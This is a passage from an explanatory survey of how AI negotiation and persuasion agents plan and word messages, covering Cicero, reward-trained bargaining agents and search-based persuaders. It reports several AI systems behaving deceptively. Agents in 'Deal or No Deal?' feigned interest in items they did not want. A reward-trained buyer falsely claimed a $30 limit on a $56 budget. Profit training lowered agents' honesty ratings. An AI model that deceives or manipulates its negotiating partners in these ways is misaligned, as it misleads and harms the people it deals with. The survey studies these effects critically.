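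| Ship the army to Norway and move into the Barents Sea against Russia | Asks what the plan for Belgium is | Announces both moves | Asks whether Russia minds an army in Norway |
| Ship the army to Norway and help France take Belgium before Germany can | Offers support into Belgium | Remarks that Germany will gain three units unless France blocks it | Asks whether Russia minds an army in Norway |

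The messages fit the plans but leave parts of them out. In the second row, Germany hears about the move into the Barents Sea, while Russia, the target of that move, gets only a polite question about Norway. In the third, Germany hears nothing about England's help for France. The planner did not choose these omissions, because an intent lists orders and cannot mark one as secret. Most likely, the language model learned from people what to leave out.

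### How good the messages were

To measure what the intents contributed, two expert players rated messages for 126 situations from human games. They compared Cicero's model with one that was also given the board state but no intent, and with one that was given only the conversation.

| Messages rated as | Conversation only | With the board | With the board and the intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the position | 62% | 84% | 87% |
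| Consistent with the agent's plan | 76% | 83% | 93% |
| Notably high quality | 21% | 29% | 37% |

Giving the model the board state prevents most factual mistakes, while giving it the intent does more to keep its messages consistent with the plan. Even the model given only the conversation contradicted the plan just a quarter of the time, probably because many messages are too vague to contradict any plan.

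The quality scores are less impressive than the others. "High quality" meant clearly better than an average player's message, so 37% is respectable, but the intent added only ten such messages out of 126. The raters had also co-written the paper and picked the situations for being interesting, although they did not know which model had produced each message. They judged how good a message looked, not whether it would have changed a player's mind.

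### The filters

The ratings are for unfiltered messages. A player who receives nonsense may stop trusting its sender, and a language model tends to write more bad messages when the conversation already contains some of its own. Cicero therefore drafts several messages and discards those that fail a series of checks.

Cicero first checks each draft for nonsense. The developers made corrupted copies of human messages by swapping place names, changing numbers, or deleting words and letting a weaker model fill the gaps. They trained 16 classifiers to tell real messages from corrupted or machine-written ones, and Cicero discards a draft if any of them flags it with enough confidence. The classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in a test set of 362 messages. In games against people, they rejected 53% of all drafts. Among messages of at least 30 characters, the median length fell by only 1.7%, although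 a filter like this could easily leave only short, safe messages such as "ok".

Some contradictions still got through. In a test game, Cicero suggested that Italy move an army to Venice, then told Italy that it disliked the move. Italy, played by one of the researchers, pointed out that the move had been Cicero's idea.

Another check compares each draft with the intent. It estimates how likely Cicero's planned move looks from the conversation, with and without the draft, and rejects the draft if including it lowers the probability by more than a small amount. If Cicero plans to move to Belgium, for example, the check should reject a message that makes that move look less likely. This check is crude. In a test on 1,013 messages, it caught 13 of the 20 real mismatches (65%) but also rejected roughly 240 of the other messages (24%). An expert who reviewed its decisions in five practice games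 found that most of the rejected messages did not clearly contradict the intent, but thought they were often bad or generic anyway.

The value filter is the only part of Cicero that judges a draft by its likely effect on the game. It takes eight drafts and, for each one, does the following:

1. It adds the draft to the conversation, as if Cicero had sent it.
2. It recalculates the anchor policies, which predict what people would do after such a conversation.
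3. It runs piKL again to predict how the players would now act, given their own interests.
4. It calculates Cicero's expected score from its planned move against the recipient's new policy.

In the earlier example, Cicero, playing France, wants English help against Burgundy. Suppose its planned attack is worth 0.21 if the English army supports it and 0.10 if the English player attacks Marseilles instead. In one draft, Cicero proposes an alliance, which raises the predicted chance of support to 59%. In another, it adds that Marseilles will be empty, which leaves the chance at 29%. The first draft is worth 0.59 × 0.21 + 0.41 × 0.10, or about 0.165, and the second about 0.132. Cicero asks for the same thing in both, so the difference comes entirely from the wording.

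Because piKL accounts for the listener's interests, a draft scores well only if it changes what the listener would plausibly do. An attractive promise or a request for a large favour is not enough on its own.

Bakhtin and colleagues wanted the filter to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the conversation too much. It therefore acts only when the expected scores of the best and worst of the eight drafts differ by at least 0.007 or by a factor of at least 1.1, which they expected to happen about 15% of the time. It then drops the three lowest-scoring drafts and picks at random from the other five, so the best draft has a one in five chance. When expert players preferred one of two messages, 62% of the time it was the one the filter had accepted, compared with 50% expected by chance.

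### Where Cicero optimises persuasion

Cicero's persuasion is therefore partly calculated and partly copied from people:

| Decision | How Cicero makes it |
|---|---|
| What to ask the listener to do | The planner picks the plausible action that is best for Cicero |
| Which of its own moves to write about | It uses its current plan |
| What to propose for later turns | It imitates people |
| Arguments, questions, tone and length | It imitates highly rated players |
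| When to write, and to whom | It imitates people, but some fixed rules make it write more often |
| Which drafts to discard | It removes likely errors and, in a minority of cases, the drafts with the lowest expected scores |

Most of Cicero's calculation goes into choosing what to request. It never practises different wordings of the same request to find out which works best. When a player agrees to one of its proposals, the reason may be that the proposal was good for both sides, and the wording may only have needed to be clear.

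The top 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player, so a model that imitated the average player would have sent too few. In simulated games against six agents that imitated people, Cicero scored 32% without its rules for writing more often. With them, it sent about four times as many messages and scored 50%.

Better messages had no such effect. Removing the intents and all the filters left Cicero's score at 35.5%, slightly higher than before, apparently because it could then send more messages. This doesn't show that wording is unimportant to people. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the imitation agents had learned that many friendly messages usually go with friendly moves, so anyone could exploit them by writing often. Against six copies of Cicero, writing more made almost no difference. The simulations could not show that the intents help Cicero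 win, so the best evidence for them is the expert ratings.

### What an intent cannot express

One of the two main limits that Bakhtin and colleagues name on Cicero's use of language is that its planner doesn't account for how a message might affect relationships later in the game. An example in Meta's public description of Cicero suggests otherwise. Italy offers Cicero, playing Austria, support for a move into the Aegean Sea. Cicero asks Italy to move to the Eastern Mediterranean instead, and Meta explains that this commits Italy more deeply to the alliance. The request may well have had that effect, but the planner has no measure of commitment, so it could only have favoured the request for the board position it predicted.

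The other limit is that an intent contains only orders, so the planner has little control over whether Cicero asks a question, explains its reasons or reveals information at a useful moment. "Please support me into Burgundy" and "Please support me into Burgundy, because Germany will attack you next" can have the same intent. The language model may write either one, and the planner cannot specify which.

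Cicero can still argue well. In one test game, it played France and wanted to keep Tunis, which Turkey, played by one of the researchers, also wanted. Cicero suggested that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey said those targets were impossible, Cicero set out the moves that would lead to the capture of Rome in the fall, and Turkey agreed. This rational persuasion worked by giving Turkey a better plan. The planner could have supplied the moves for the current turn, but responding to the objection with an explanation was the language model's contribution, as was the wording.

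The developers considered richer intents that would also specify a tone, a third player's moves or which orders to discuss. They decided against these because richer intents would be harder to label in human messages, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to be rare in the language model's training data.

### Newer systems

Language models can now write a fluent message for almost any instruction, so developers no longer need millions of labelled examples to turn a planner's decisions into messages. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, a simulator plays the other side and decides each move and price. A language model then words the message, with instructions to repeat the exact price, keep the move and add no new facts or side offers. The simulator also supplies cues for sentiment and strategy, and can set how aggressive, polite or wordy the message should be.

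*FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that thousands of sellers have tried on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. A language model picks a move, such as a counter-offer, and a simple formula picks a price between two limits. The developers found that messages for the same move became repetitive, so they added seven "language skills", including stressing the item's quality, offering a gift, joking, and warning that the item may soon sell out. The system picks one at random each time, regardless of who the buyer is or whether the item is really likely to sell out.

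A language model on its own reached a deal in 55% of its conversations, and the full system did so in 69%, as judged by GPT-4o. Adding only a component that tracked the buyer's latest price raised the model's rate to 68%, while adding only the language skills raised it to 60%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from keeping track of the price.

Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, don't let the language model set prices. Their broker hires trucking companies using a formula that raises its offer over time, and any language model only puts the offer into words. They compared it with a small language model that set its own prices, using simulated truckers. The formula saved 69% of the available price range in completed deals, against 64% for the language model. The language model made somewhat more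 deals, but the difference was within the margin of error. It also withdrew or lowered an earlier offer 2.6 times per negotiation on average, which the formula never did. The formula doesn't use the trucker's messages at all, so neither tricks nor good reasons can get the trucker a higher price.

Other developers let one language model both choose the moves and write the messages. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which lets any language model play the full game, the model summarises each round of talks, listing the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out. It then chooses its orders from this summary without seeing the full conversation. The model records its intentions only after talking, and no separate planner estimates the value of the moves it intends to make.

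*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a written plan is enough to make a language model negotiate well. Two copies of a model bargained over ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty. When the researchers told the seller what the buyer cared about most, the seller usually understood the information but used it to please the buyer, which improved the buyer's results and worsened its own. The researchers then required the agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. The experiment used models from 2025 and no human negotiators, so it may understate what the best current models can do with people. Still, writing down a trade is much easier than working out whether a different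 trade would be better, which Cicero's planner does before its language model starts writing a message.

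## Training an agent's language by reward

A developer can also build an agent without a planner. The agent writes whole messages, including the offers, and is trained by reinforcement learning, with the final deal as its score. If a plea or a threat lowers the price, the agent should learn to use it, even if no developer thought of it.

Training by reward could fill a gap in Cicero, whose planner can't choose between a bare request and a request with a reason. But the agent receives a single score at the end, which reflects both the offer and the words. That makes it hard to tell whether a trained agent has become more persuasive or has just learned to ask for more.

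### Dividing books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017) trained an agent's language by reward, using the same game of books, hats and balls as Yarats and Lewis. Each player has private values for the five to seven items, which add up to 10 points for each player. The players chat about how to divide the items, then separately record what they agreed. If the records differ, or the players give up, both score zero.

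The researchers collected 5,808 conversations between paid workers and trained a network to predict every word. The resulting imitator was fluent but compromised too easily. They then had a copy of it practise against the original, which stayed fixed. After each practice conversation, every word the copy had written received a credit of

γ^(T−t) · (r − μ)

Here r is the agent's score, μ is its average score so far, T is the length of the conversation, t is the word's position in it, and γ is 0.95. If the agent scores 8 and its average is 6, the last word gets a credit of 2, and a word ten places earlier gets 2 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 1.2. Positive credit makes a word more likely in similar situations. In "I need the hats", the word "need" gets almost the same credit as "hats", so the method doesn't distinguish the offer from its wording.

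Lewis and colleagues also had the agent simulate how the conversation might continue after each of several possible messages, then send the message with the best average result. In the table below, a conversation without a deal counts as zero.

| Agent | Score against the imitator | Score against people | People's score | Conversations with people ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 77% |
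| Trained by reward | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67% |
| Simulated continuations | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72% |
| Both methods | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57% |

Reward training raised the agent's score against the imitator from 5.4 to 7.1, but lowered its score against people from 4.7 to 4.3. It scored slightly higher on the deals it made with people, but made fewer deals. The agent that used both methods outscored its human partners by 4.6 to 4.2, but only because they scored much lower than the plain imitator's partners had. Its own score was no higher than the plain imitator's.

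People often walked away with nothing rather than give in to a partner that kept rephrasing the same demand. Repetition had worked better on the imitator, so practice had rewarded it. The agent using both methods also tended to open a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that such phrases usually came at the end of the human conversations, when nobody was still arguing, so the agent predicted that they would help get an offer accepted. Russia's false thanks fooled Cicero's imitation model for much the same reason.

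In the best-known result, agents bargained with items they didn't want. In one conversation, only the two hats were worth anything to the agent. It first offered its partner the ball in exchange for everything else, including four books. When the partner refused, it gave up the books and the ball, kept the hats and scored a perfect 10. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases like this and concluded that their agents had learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. The tactic can mislead a partner, but the example doesn't show that the agent had worked out what its partner would believe, because an agent that simply opened by asking for nearly everything would produce the same conversation.

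### Drift away from human language

Lewis and colleagues kept the practice partner fixed because, when both agents learned during self-play, their language drifted away from human language. The researchers also trained the agent on human conversations again after every four reward updates. In Cicero's self-play, the fixed anchor policy similarly keeps the agent's moves close to human play.

Some drift remained. When predicting each word of human messages, the imitator was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.5 equally likely words, compared with 5.9 for the reward-trained agent. This may partly reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse language. Either change can go unnoticed while the score rises. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019), a later study of the same game, measured the human-likeness and diversity of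 messages separately from the reward.

Today's language models start with a much better command of language, but reward can still damage it. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained models of four sizes to sell to other language models. One version of the largest began 30% of its messages with the same three words. A version of the smallest, trained with much bigger adjustments at each step, improved its average score even though it began 53% of its messages with "I appreciate" and left stray fragments of the code for its offers in 92% of them.

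### Persuasive trades in Settlers of Catan

*Evaluating Persuasion Strategies and Deep Reinforcement Learning methods for Negotiation Dialogue agents* (Keizer, Guhe and colleagues, 2017) came closer to testing words and offers separately. People played Settlers of Catan, a board game in which players trade resources such as wheat and clay to build settlements. Each person played against three copies of the same program and negotiated trades by chat.

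Researchers wrote the rules by hand for one game-playing program, which could give a reason with its offers, such as that the wheat on offer would let the other player build a settlement immediately. Another program used reinforcement learning to choose among 70 possible trade offers and three kinds of reply, with a reward based on points in the game. It learned what to trade, but its wording played no part in the training.

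If everyone played equally well, people would win 25% of games. They won 5 of 17 against a program with hand-written trading rules and no persuasion, 4 of 15 against the persuasive one, and 2 of 11 against the reward-trained one. All three used the same strategy on the board. A single game going the other way would have reversed the difference between the first two. Keizer and colleagues acknowledge that their 62 games are too few for strong claims. Board strategy seems to have mattered much more than giving reasons, since people won 7 of 10 games against a persuasive program with a weaker board strategy.

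### Rewarding a language model for the price

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a modern language model in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. A buyer and a seller haggle over products from Amazon, and the buyer can send at most six messages. Both are copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, but only the buyer is trained. The researchers used 802 products for training and kept 128 for testing.

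Each message has three parts. The agent first writes its reasoning, which the other side never sees. It then writes dialogue, which the other side reads, and finally an action, a formal move such as offering $30, accepting, rejecting or quitting. Only the action counts towards a deal, so a program can score the result without interpreting the conversation.

If the two sides agree on a price, the buyer's reward is

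R = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|

When the budget is higher than the seller's cost, the buyer's score is its share of the surplus. The score is 1 if the buyer pays only the cost and 0 if it spends the whole budget. The buyer also scores 0 if there is no deal. If the buyer breaks the format or offers more than its budget, the negotiation ends with a score of −1.

For some products, the seller's cost is higher than the buyer's budget. The program blocks any sale below cost, so a completed deal would exceed the budget by at least the difference. The reward formula then gives −1 or less, and the researchers set any lower value to −1. The buyer's best choice is to walk away, which gives a reward of 0. The reward doesn't depend on whether the buyer tells the truth or how the seller feels about the deal.

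### Learning from groups of negotiations

The training method, group-relative policy optimisation, runs several negotiations over the same product, here eight, and compares their rewards. Suppose the buyer has a budget of $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24, and that two negotiations end at $30, four at $45, and two without a deal.

| Result | Reward | Compared with the group average of 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
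| $30 | 0.79 | +0.43 |
| $45 | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| No deal | 0 | −0.37 |

Training makes the buyer more likely to write what it wrote in the $30 negotiations and less likely to write what it wrote in the failed ones. The $45 deals have little effect because they are close to average. The group average serves as the expected result for this product, so the method doesn't need a separate value function. But it assigns the same credit to the opening price, the later concessions and every sentence in between.

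Each training iteration covered 64 products and 512 negotiations, for a total of about 30,000 negotiations over 60 iterations. Liu and colleagues set the penalty for departing from the original model to zero, so the buyer's training had no equivalent of piKL's anchor or the return to human conversations in *Deal or No Deal?*. However, the buyer's messages still had to work on a seller that had not changed.

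### Four phases of training

The untrained buyer tended to open close to its budget. Its behaviour then changed in four phases:

| Iterations | Opening offer | Results | Liu and colleagues' name for the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Falls steeply | Lower prices bring higher rewards | Aggressive greed |
| 12–20 | Reaches a low point | Fewest deals of the whole run, and reward levels off | Temporary deadlock |
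| 20–30 | Rises slightly and steadies | Deals recover, and reward rises again | Rational concession |
| 30–60 | Falls again | Deals stay at about 90%, and reward keeps rising | Advanced persuasion |

The deadlock follows from the reward. With the budget and cost above, a buyer that paid $25 in four out of ten negotiations and failed in the rest would average a reward of 0.38, while one that paid $35 in nine out of ten would average 0.58. The very low opening offers produced a few excellent deals and many rewards of zero, so training moved the buyer towards offers that the seller would discuss.

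The average reward on products where a deal was possible rose from 0.02 to 0.83 by the end of training. The buyer almost stopped offering more than its budget within the first few iterations.

Reward training doesn't always produce a tougher bargainer. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained models to imitate sample negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led them to close fewer deals. Reward training then recovered the lost deals but reduced the models' share of the surplus. The researchers blame their reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and foolishly accepting an offer.

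### A $70 bottle of cologne

Liu and colleagues illustrate the change with a bottle of cologne listed at $70. The buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24, so the surplus is $32.76.

The untrained buyer opens at $50, and the seller asks for $60. The buyer then offers $56, says this is its maximum, and gets the bottle. Its reward is (56 − 56)/32.76 = 0.

The trained buyer opens at $10 and says it is "really tight on budget". The seller answers that it can't go below $30. The buyer offers $25, and the seller asks for $35. The buyer then offers $30 and says it can't go higher, and the seller accepts. The reward is (56 − 30)/32.76, or about 0.79.

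### Tests against other sellers

The researchers compared the trained buyer with other language models that had received only instructions. The strongest of these was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer versions have since replaced. They also tried different sellers.

| Seller | Trained buyer: reward | Trained buyer: deals | GPT-5.4: reward | GPT-5.4: deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same seller as in training | 0.77 | 92% | 0.40 | 92% |
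| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 75% | 0.18 | 91% |
| Begging | 0.70 | 77% | 0.38 | 89% |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 73% | 0.13 or 0.23 | 64% |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 40% | 0.00 or 0.03 | 7% |

(The paper gives two different rewards for GPT-5.4 against the insulting and unyielding sellers. The trained buyer is ahead either way.)

The trained buyer also beat Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, which scored 0.34. Liu and colleagues conclude that training of this kind matters far more than size. However, their buyer had practised against this seller about 30,000 times, while its rivals had never met it, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of practice than about the effect of size. The three hostile sellers were the same training seller with an extra paragraph of instructions. Against GPT-5.4, the only really new opponent, the trained buyer's reward fell by almost half but was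 still more than double any rival's.

### Did the buyer learn to persuade?

Low opening offers led to deadlock in the second phase but not in the fourth, so Liu and colleagues argue that the buyer must have learned something else in between. They think it learned how to talk the seller down. The results with the unyielding seller offer some support. That seller was instructed to refuse almost every offer, so a low opening price alone doesn't obviously explain why the trained buyer made so many more deals with it than GPT-5.4 did.

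But the buyer could also have learned to make better offers later in the conversation. Going from $10 to $25 and then $30 is a different strategy from going from $10 to $12, even if the buyer says the same things. Liu and colleagues did not separate the effects of the words and the prices with an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. They note that conversations grew longer in the fourth phase, which would fit more talking, but they report in their appendix that conversations settled at a shorter length where a deal was possible.

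In the cologne example, most of the trained buyer's gain seems to have come from its opening message, which offered $10 and mentioned a tight budget. The seller named $30 in its first reply, whereas it had demanded $60 when the untrained buyer offered $50. The later talk may have helped to bring the seller back from $35 to $30, which is worth 0.15 in reward, and the seller does mention in its hidden reasoning that the buyer had "capped" its offer. The opening message was hardly original, because the buyer's instructions contain a sample in which a buyer says it is tight on budget and asks to pay $10.

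A first number influences later judgements, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler which found that opening offers predict final prices in human negotiations. Bergemann's team also ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five language models. The most successful model opened aggressively and then made concessions, and it gained the highest share of the surplus and closed the most deals. The team also describes earlier agents that learned to bargain from eBay records and used no language. Those agents did better than people by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer, so the strategy can work without persuasive writing.

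Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers changed in the same way. Before training, the largest seller named specific terms in its first message in 26% of negotiations. The version trained with bigger adjustments did this in almost 100%. But the seller that improved the most opened with specific terms in only 21%, so opening offers can't be the whole explanation. The researchers say it would take a test of sellers with a fixed opening to find out whether opening offers cause the improvement.

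Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, ran a test of this kind on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. In their game, both sides submit a price and a message at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint once the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The researchers compared normal negotiations with ones in which the agents saw only each other's prices. In the version where the buyer knew both sides' limits and the seller did not, they found:

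- Reward training for the buyer lowered the price by 22% of the surplus with messages, but by only 1% without them.
- A reward-trained seller kept its higher prices without messages, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%.

This is the best evidence that reward can teach an agent to use words effectively. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the trained buyer exploits the messages while the trained seller relies on aggressive offers, though the seller apparently needed messages to close its deals. Removing the messages is an imperfect test because it silences both sides and puts the trained agent in a situation it never practised. A cleaner experiment would keep the trained agent's prices and replace its sentences with neutral ones. Liu and colleagues could easily run this experiment because their format already separates dialogue from action.

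### False statements that pay

The trained buyer said it could go no higher than $30, but its budget was $56. The untrained buyer stated its true maximum and got a reward of 0. The reward formula has no term for lying, but in this pair of conversations it gave the higher reward to the buyer that made a false claim. A seller following Farrell and Rabin's reasoning would have ignored the $30 claim.

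Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured the effect more systematically by having another language model rate the agents' honesty about their price limits, from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interests). Training an agent for profit lowered its rating by 0.35 points when it was the buyer and by up to 0.72 when it was the seller.

### Why people may respond differently

Liu and colleagues did not test their buyer on people. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the method in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* to a seller that divides a limited number of messages among several buyers, which were again simulated. They again report that anchoring and probing emerged from training.

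The simulated seller in the cologne example is unusually easy to bargain down. Its instructions tell it to get a high price but to sell only above cost, and it has no other customers. The lowest price a real shop should accept depends on its BATNA. If the shop can expect to sell the bottle to someone else for $60 next week, it should refuse $30, even though it paid only $23.24. Its owner may also find an offer of $10 insulting and stop replying. People walked away from the reward-trained agents in *Deal or No Deal?*, and most people walked away from He and colleagues' programs trained for their own gain.

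An agent can also learn the weaknesses of a particular model. In one of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments, the trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on a typical deal, which most people would notice. The version of Tabacof and Joglekar's smallest seller that kept writing "I appreciate" made most of its gains against a test buyer from OpenAI, whose models it had also practised on, and did much worse against one from Anthropic.

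Studies of simulated customers suggest the same, although they cover service tasks rather than haggling. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models were more cooperative and more like one another than the people were, and they objected less often when a conversation went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which used participants from four countries, found that testing with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

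Training agents with better simulated users may help. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulated user trained on human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Agents that practised with it did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents that practised with GPT-5.5. Those nine were also language models, so the result doesn't show how the agents would do with people.

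## Planning ahead within a conversation

An agent can plan during a conversation as well as rely on habits it learned beforehand through reward training. Before each message, it predicts how the listener would react to several things it could say and picks the most promising. An early example is the agent in *Deal or No Deal?* that simulated how the conversation might continue.

Cicero also looks ahead, but its planning algorithm, piKL, plans moves on a board. The methods described here plan the conversation itself. Each move is usually a dialogue act, which is the function of a message, such as making a logical appeal or proposing a donation. Planners work with acts because they can compare half a dozen of them but not every possible sentence.

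### Searching through possible replies

*Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) adapts a search method from programs that play Go. Its system, GDP-Zero, tries to persuade people to donate to the charity Save the Children. Based on the conversation so far, it chooses the next act from a list of seven dialogue acts and writes a message to carry it out. It needs no training because ChatGPT suggests the acts, writes both the persuader's messages and the listener's replies, and judges how close the listener is to donating.

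The search builds a tree whose branches are sequences of acts. In each round, it does the following:

1. It follows the tree from the current point in the conversation. At each step it takes the act with the highest total of two numbers: the act's average score so far, and a bonus of √N/(1 + n). Here N is the number of choices the search has made at that point, and n is the number of times it has chosen that act.
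2. ChatGPT writes the messages and replies for the acts along the way.
3. When the search reaches a new point, it asks ChatGPT 15 times which act should come next, to get a rough probability for each.
4. It scores the new point by adding a question about donating and having ChatGPT answer ten times as the listener. A donation counts as 1, a positive reaction as 0.5, a neutral one as 0, a negative one as −0.5 and a refusal as −1.
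5. It updates the average score of every act on the path.

Suppose the ten answers include three donations, four positive reactions, two neutral ones and one negative one. The score is (3 + 2 + 0 − 0.5)/10 = 0.45. Now suppose the search has made 16 choices at one point in the conversation, including a logical appeal nine times, with an average score of 0.45, and an emotional appeal twice, with an average of 0.10. The totals are 0.45 + 4/10 = 0.85 for the logical appeal and 0.10 + 4/3 = 1.43 for the emotional one. The emotional appeal has the higher total, so the search tries it again in case the first two results were bad luck. After the last round, GDP-Zero picks the act it has chosen most often and sends the best-scoring message already written for that act.

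GDP-Zero stores each sequence of acts with up to three versions of the conversation, rather than a single one. A Go program can store the exact position after each move because a move has only one result, but a listener could answer the same appeal in many ways. If the search relied on a single reply, an odd one would distort all the planning after it. In Yu and colleagues' tests, this way of storing conversations did more than any other design choice to make the messages persuasive.

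GDP-Zero's search is slow. The researchers took 154 points from 20 recorded conversations and, for each, asked ChatGPT which message it found more persuasive, GDP-Zero's or the one ChatGPT had written without planning.

| Rounds of search | Time per message | Comparisons won by GDP-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 seconds | 50.7% |
| 10 | 36 seconds | 50.9% |
| 20 | 75 seconds | 53.2% |
| 50 | 740 seconds | 59.3% |

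A result of 50% would mean no difference, so planning had a clear effect only when it took twelve minutes per message. Changing a setting that encourages exploration raised the ten-round result to 57.8%. ChatGPT is also a doubtful judge of persuasion, since it tended to favour longer messages.

Yu and colleagues then paid workers to chat with one of three systems and rate it. The workers knew they were talking to a chatbot. Forty rated the ten-round version of GDP-Zero, 35 rated ChatGPT without planning, and 36 rated a system that followed a strategy written by experts. On a five-point scale, GDP-Zero scored 4.30 for increasing people's intention to donate, compared with 3.77 for plain ChatGPT and 4.08 for the expert strategy. People also rated GDP-Zero less manipulative than plain ChatGPT (2.29 against 2.96). But they reported only a slightly higher probability of donating (0.79 against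 0.73), and the researchers don't mark that difference as significant.

The results are opinions that small groups of people gave after a chat, and the study used the April 2023 version of ChatGPT. Still, this method is the only one of the three planning methods in this section that its developers tested on people.

### Learning to predict reactions

*Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) replaced the search with a small trained network. The network takes a conversation, a strategy and a description of a possible future, and estimates how likely the strategy is to lead to that future, whereas Cicero's value function gives a single score.

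To train it, the researchers generated 2,500 conversations in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, asked a copy of itself for a donation of up to $2. Donations averaged only $0.21, but the method needs varied examples rather than good ones. A language model summarised each stage of each conversation and converted the summary into a list of numbers. For each stage, the training program picked a random later stage of the same conversation to predict. The language model that writes the messages needs no further training, so a developer can use one that is available only through a company's paid service.

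During a conversation, the agent works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes a strategy in a sentence.
2. A language model imagines two good outcomes and two bad ones.
3. The network estimates the probability of each.
4. GPT-4 reads the outcomes and their probabilities, and may revise its strategy once before it writes the message.

In one example, a donor calls donations a waste of money, and the agent plans to talk about the charity's achievements. The network predicts an 11% chance that the donor will become curious and a 58% chance that they will stay unconvinced. The agent decides instead to address the doubts directly by offering financial reports and outside endorsements.

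Hong and colleagues compared average donations over 100 test conversations:

| Method | Average donation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, reasoning before each message | $0.54 |
| GDP-Zero, 5 simulations | $0.47 |
| GDP-Zero, 30 simulations | $0.74 |
| Learned predictions, full method | $0.87 |
| Learned predictions, but only of overall success | $0.53 |
| Learned predictions, but choosing among five strategies instead of revising one | $0.61 |

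The last two rows suggest that a bare score helps a language model little, and that seeing what might go wrong and having a chance to respond to it matters more. The method is also much faster than searching. In the researchers' other tasks, online shopping and a game of hidden roles, it took five or six seconds per decision, while the best search methods took 46 to 62 seconds.

However, GPT-3.5 simulated the donors in these tests, with instructions to be sceptical, and the network had learned from 2,500 conversations with donors of the same kind, whereas GDP-Zero had only its own predictions about them. Like Liu and colleagues' buyer, the agent may have learned the habits of one simulated partner. A developer would also have to train a new network for every new task.

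### When the listener plans too

GDP-Zero and the agent from Hong and colleagues treat the listener as someone who reacts. A person who is negotiating also plans, and may expect the agent to plan too. In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) accounted for this by modeling the conversation as a formal game and solving it for both sides.

A player's move in this game is an instruction to a language model, such as "use an assertive tone". The model's actual message is treated as a chance event, like a roll of dice, because the same instruction can produce different wordings. When the conversation ends, another language model works out what each side gained. The researchers built three such games:

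- scheduling a meeting, where the instruction is the day to propose;
- trading fruit, where it is a tone;
- debating, where it is one of Aristotle's modes of persuasion: logic, the speaker's character or emotion.

The solver, called counterfactual regret minimisation, plays the game repeatedly. At each decision point, it calculates the player's regret for each alternative, which is how much more the player would have gained by choosing it. If a calm tone earned 2, while an assertive one would have earned 5 and a submissive one 3, the regrets are 3 and 1. In the next round, the solver therefore chooses the assertive tone 75% of the time and the submissive one 25%. The other player adjusts in the same way. Averaged over many rounds, their choices approach a form of equilibrium. The solver outputs a probability for each instruction at each decision point, and the language model receives an instruction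 drawn from those probabilities.

Across 200 games of each type, a player that switched from no guidance to the solver's advice gained 0.106 in debates, where the judge awards either 0 or 1. The gains were 0.037 in scheduling and 0.038 in fruit trading. If both players were already following the solver, neither could gain more than about 0.02 by doing something else.

The solver can choose only from a list of instructions, so Gemp and colleagues also tried a method that adds new ones. It tests random instructions against the current equilibrium and keeps the most profitable. In the fruit game, "submissive" was at first the most common tone in equilibrium, and the method later added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic".

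Solving a conversation this way takes a lot of computation. Even with four tones and four messages, there are 4⁴ = 256 sequences of instructions, and a language model must write the messages for each and evaluate the result. The researchers trained a small network to predict the solver's choices in new games. The network helped in fruit trading but apparently not in scheduling.

All the players and judges were versions of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. The researchers suggest that a submissive tone may work by making another language model feel responsible for a fair result, so there is little reason to expect the same tone to work on people. The solver assumes that both sides have the same instructions to choose from and the same kind of payoffs, which is rarely true of a shop and its customer.

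### How closely language models follow an equilibrium

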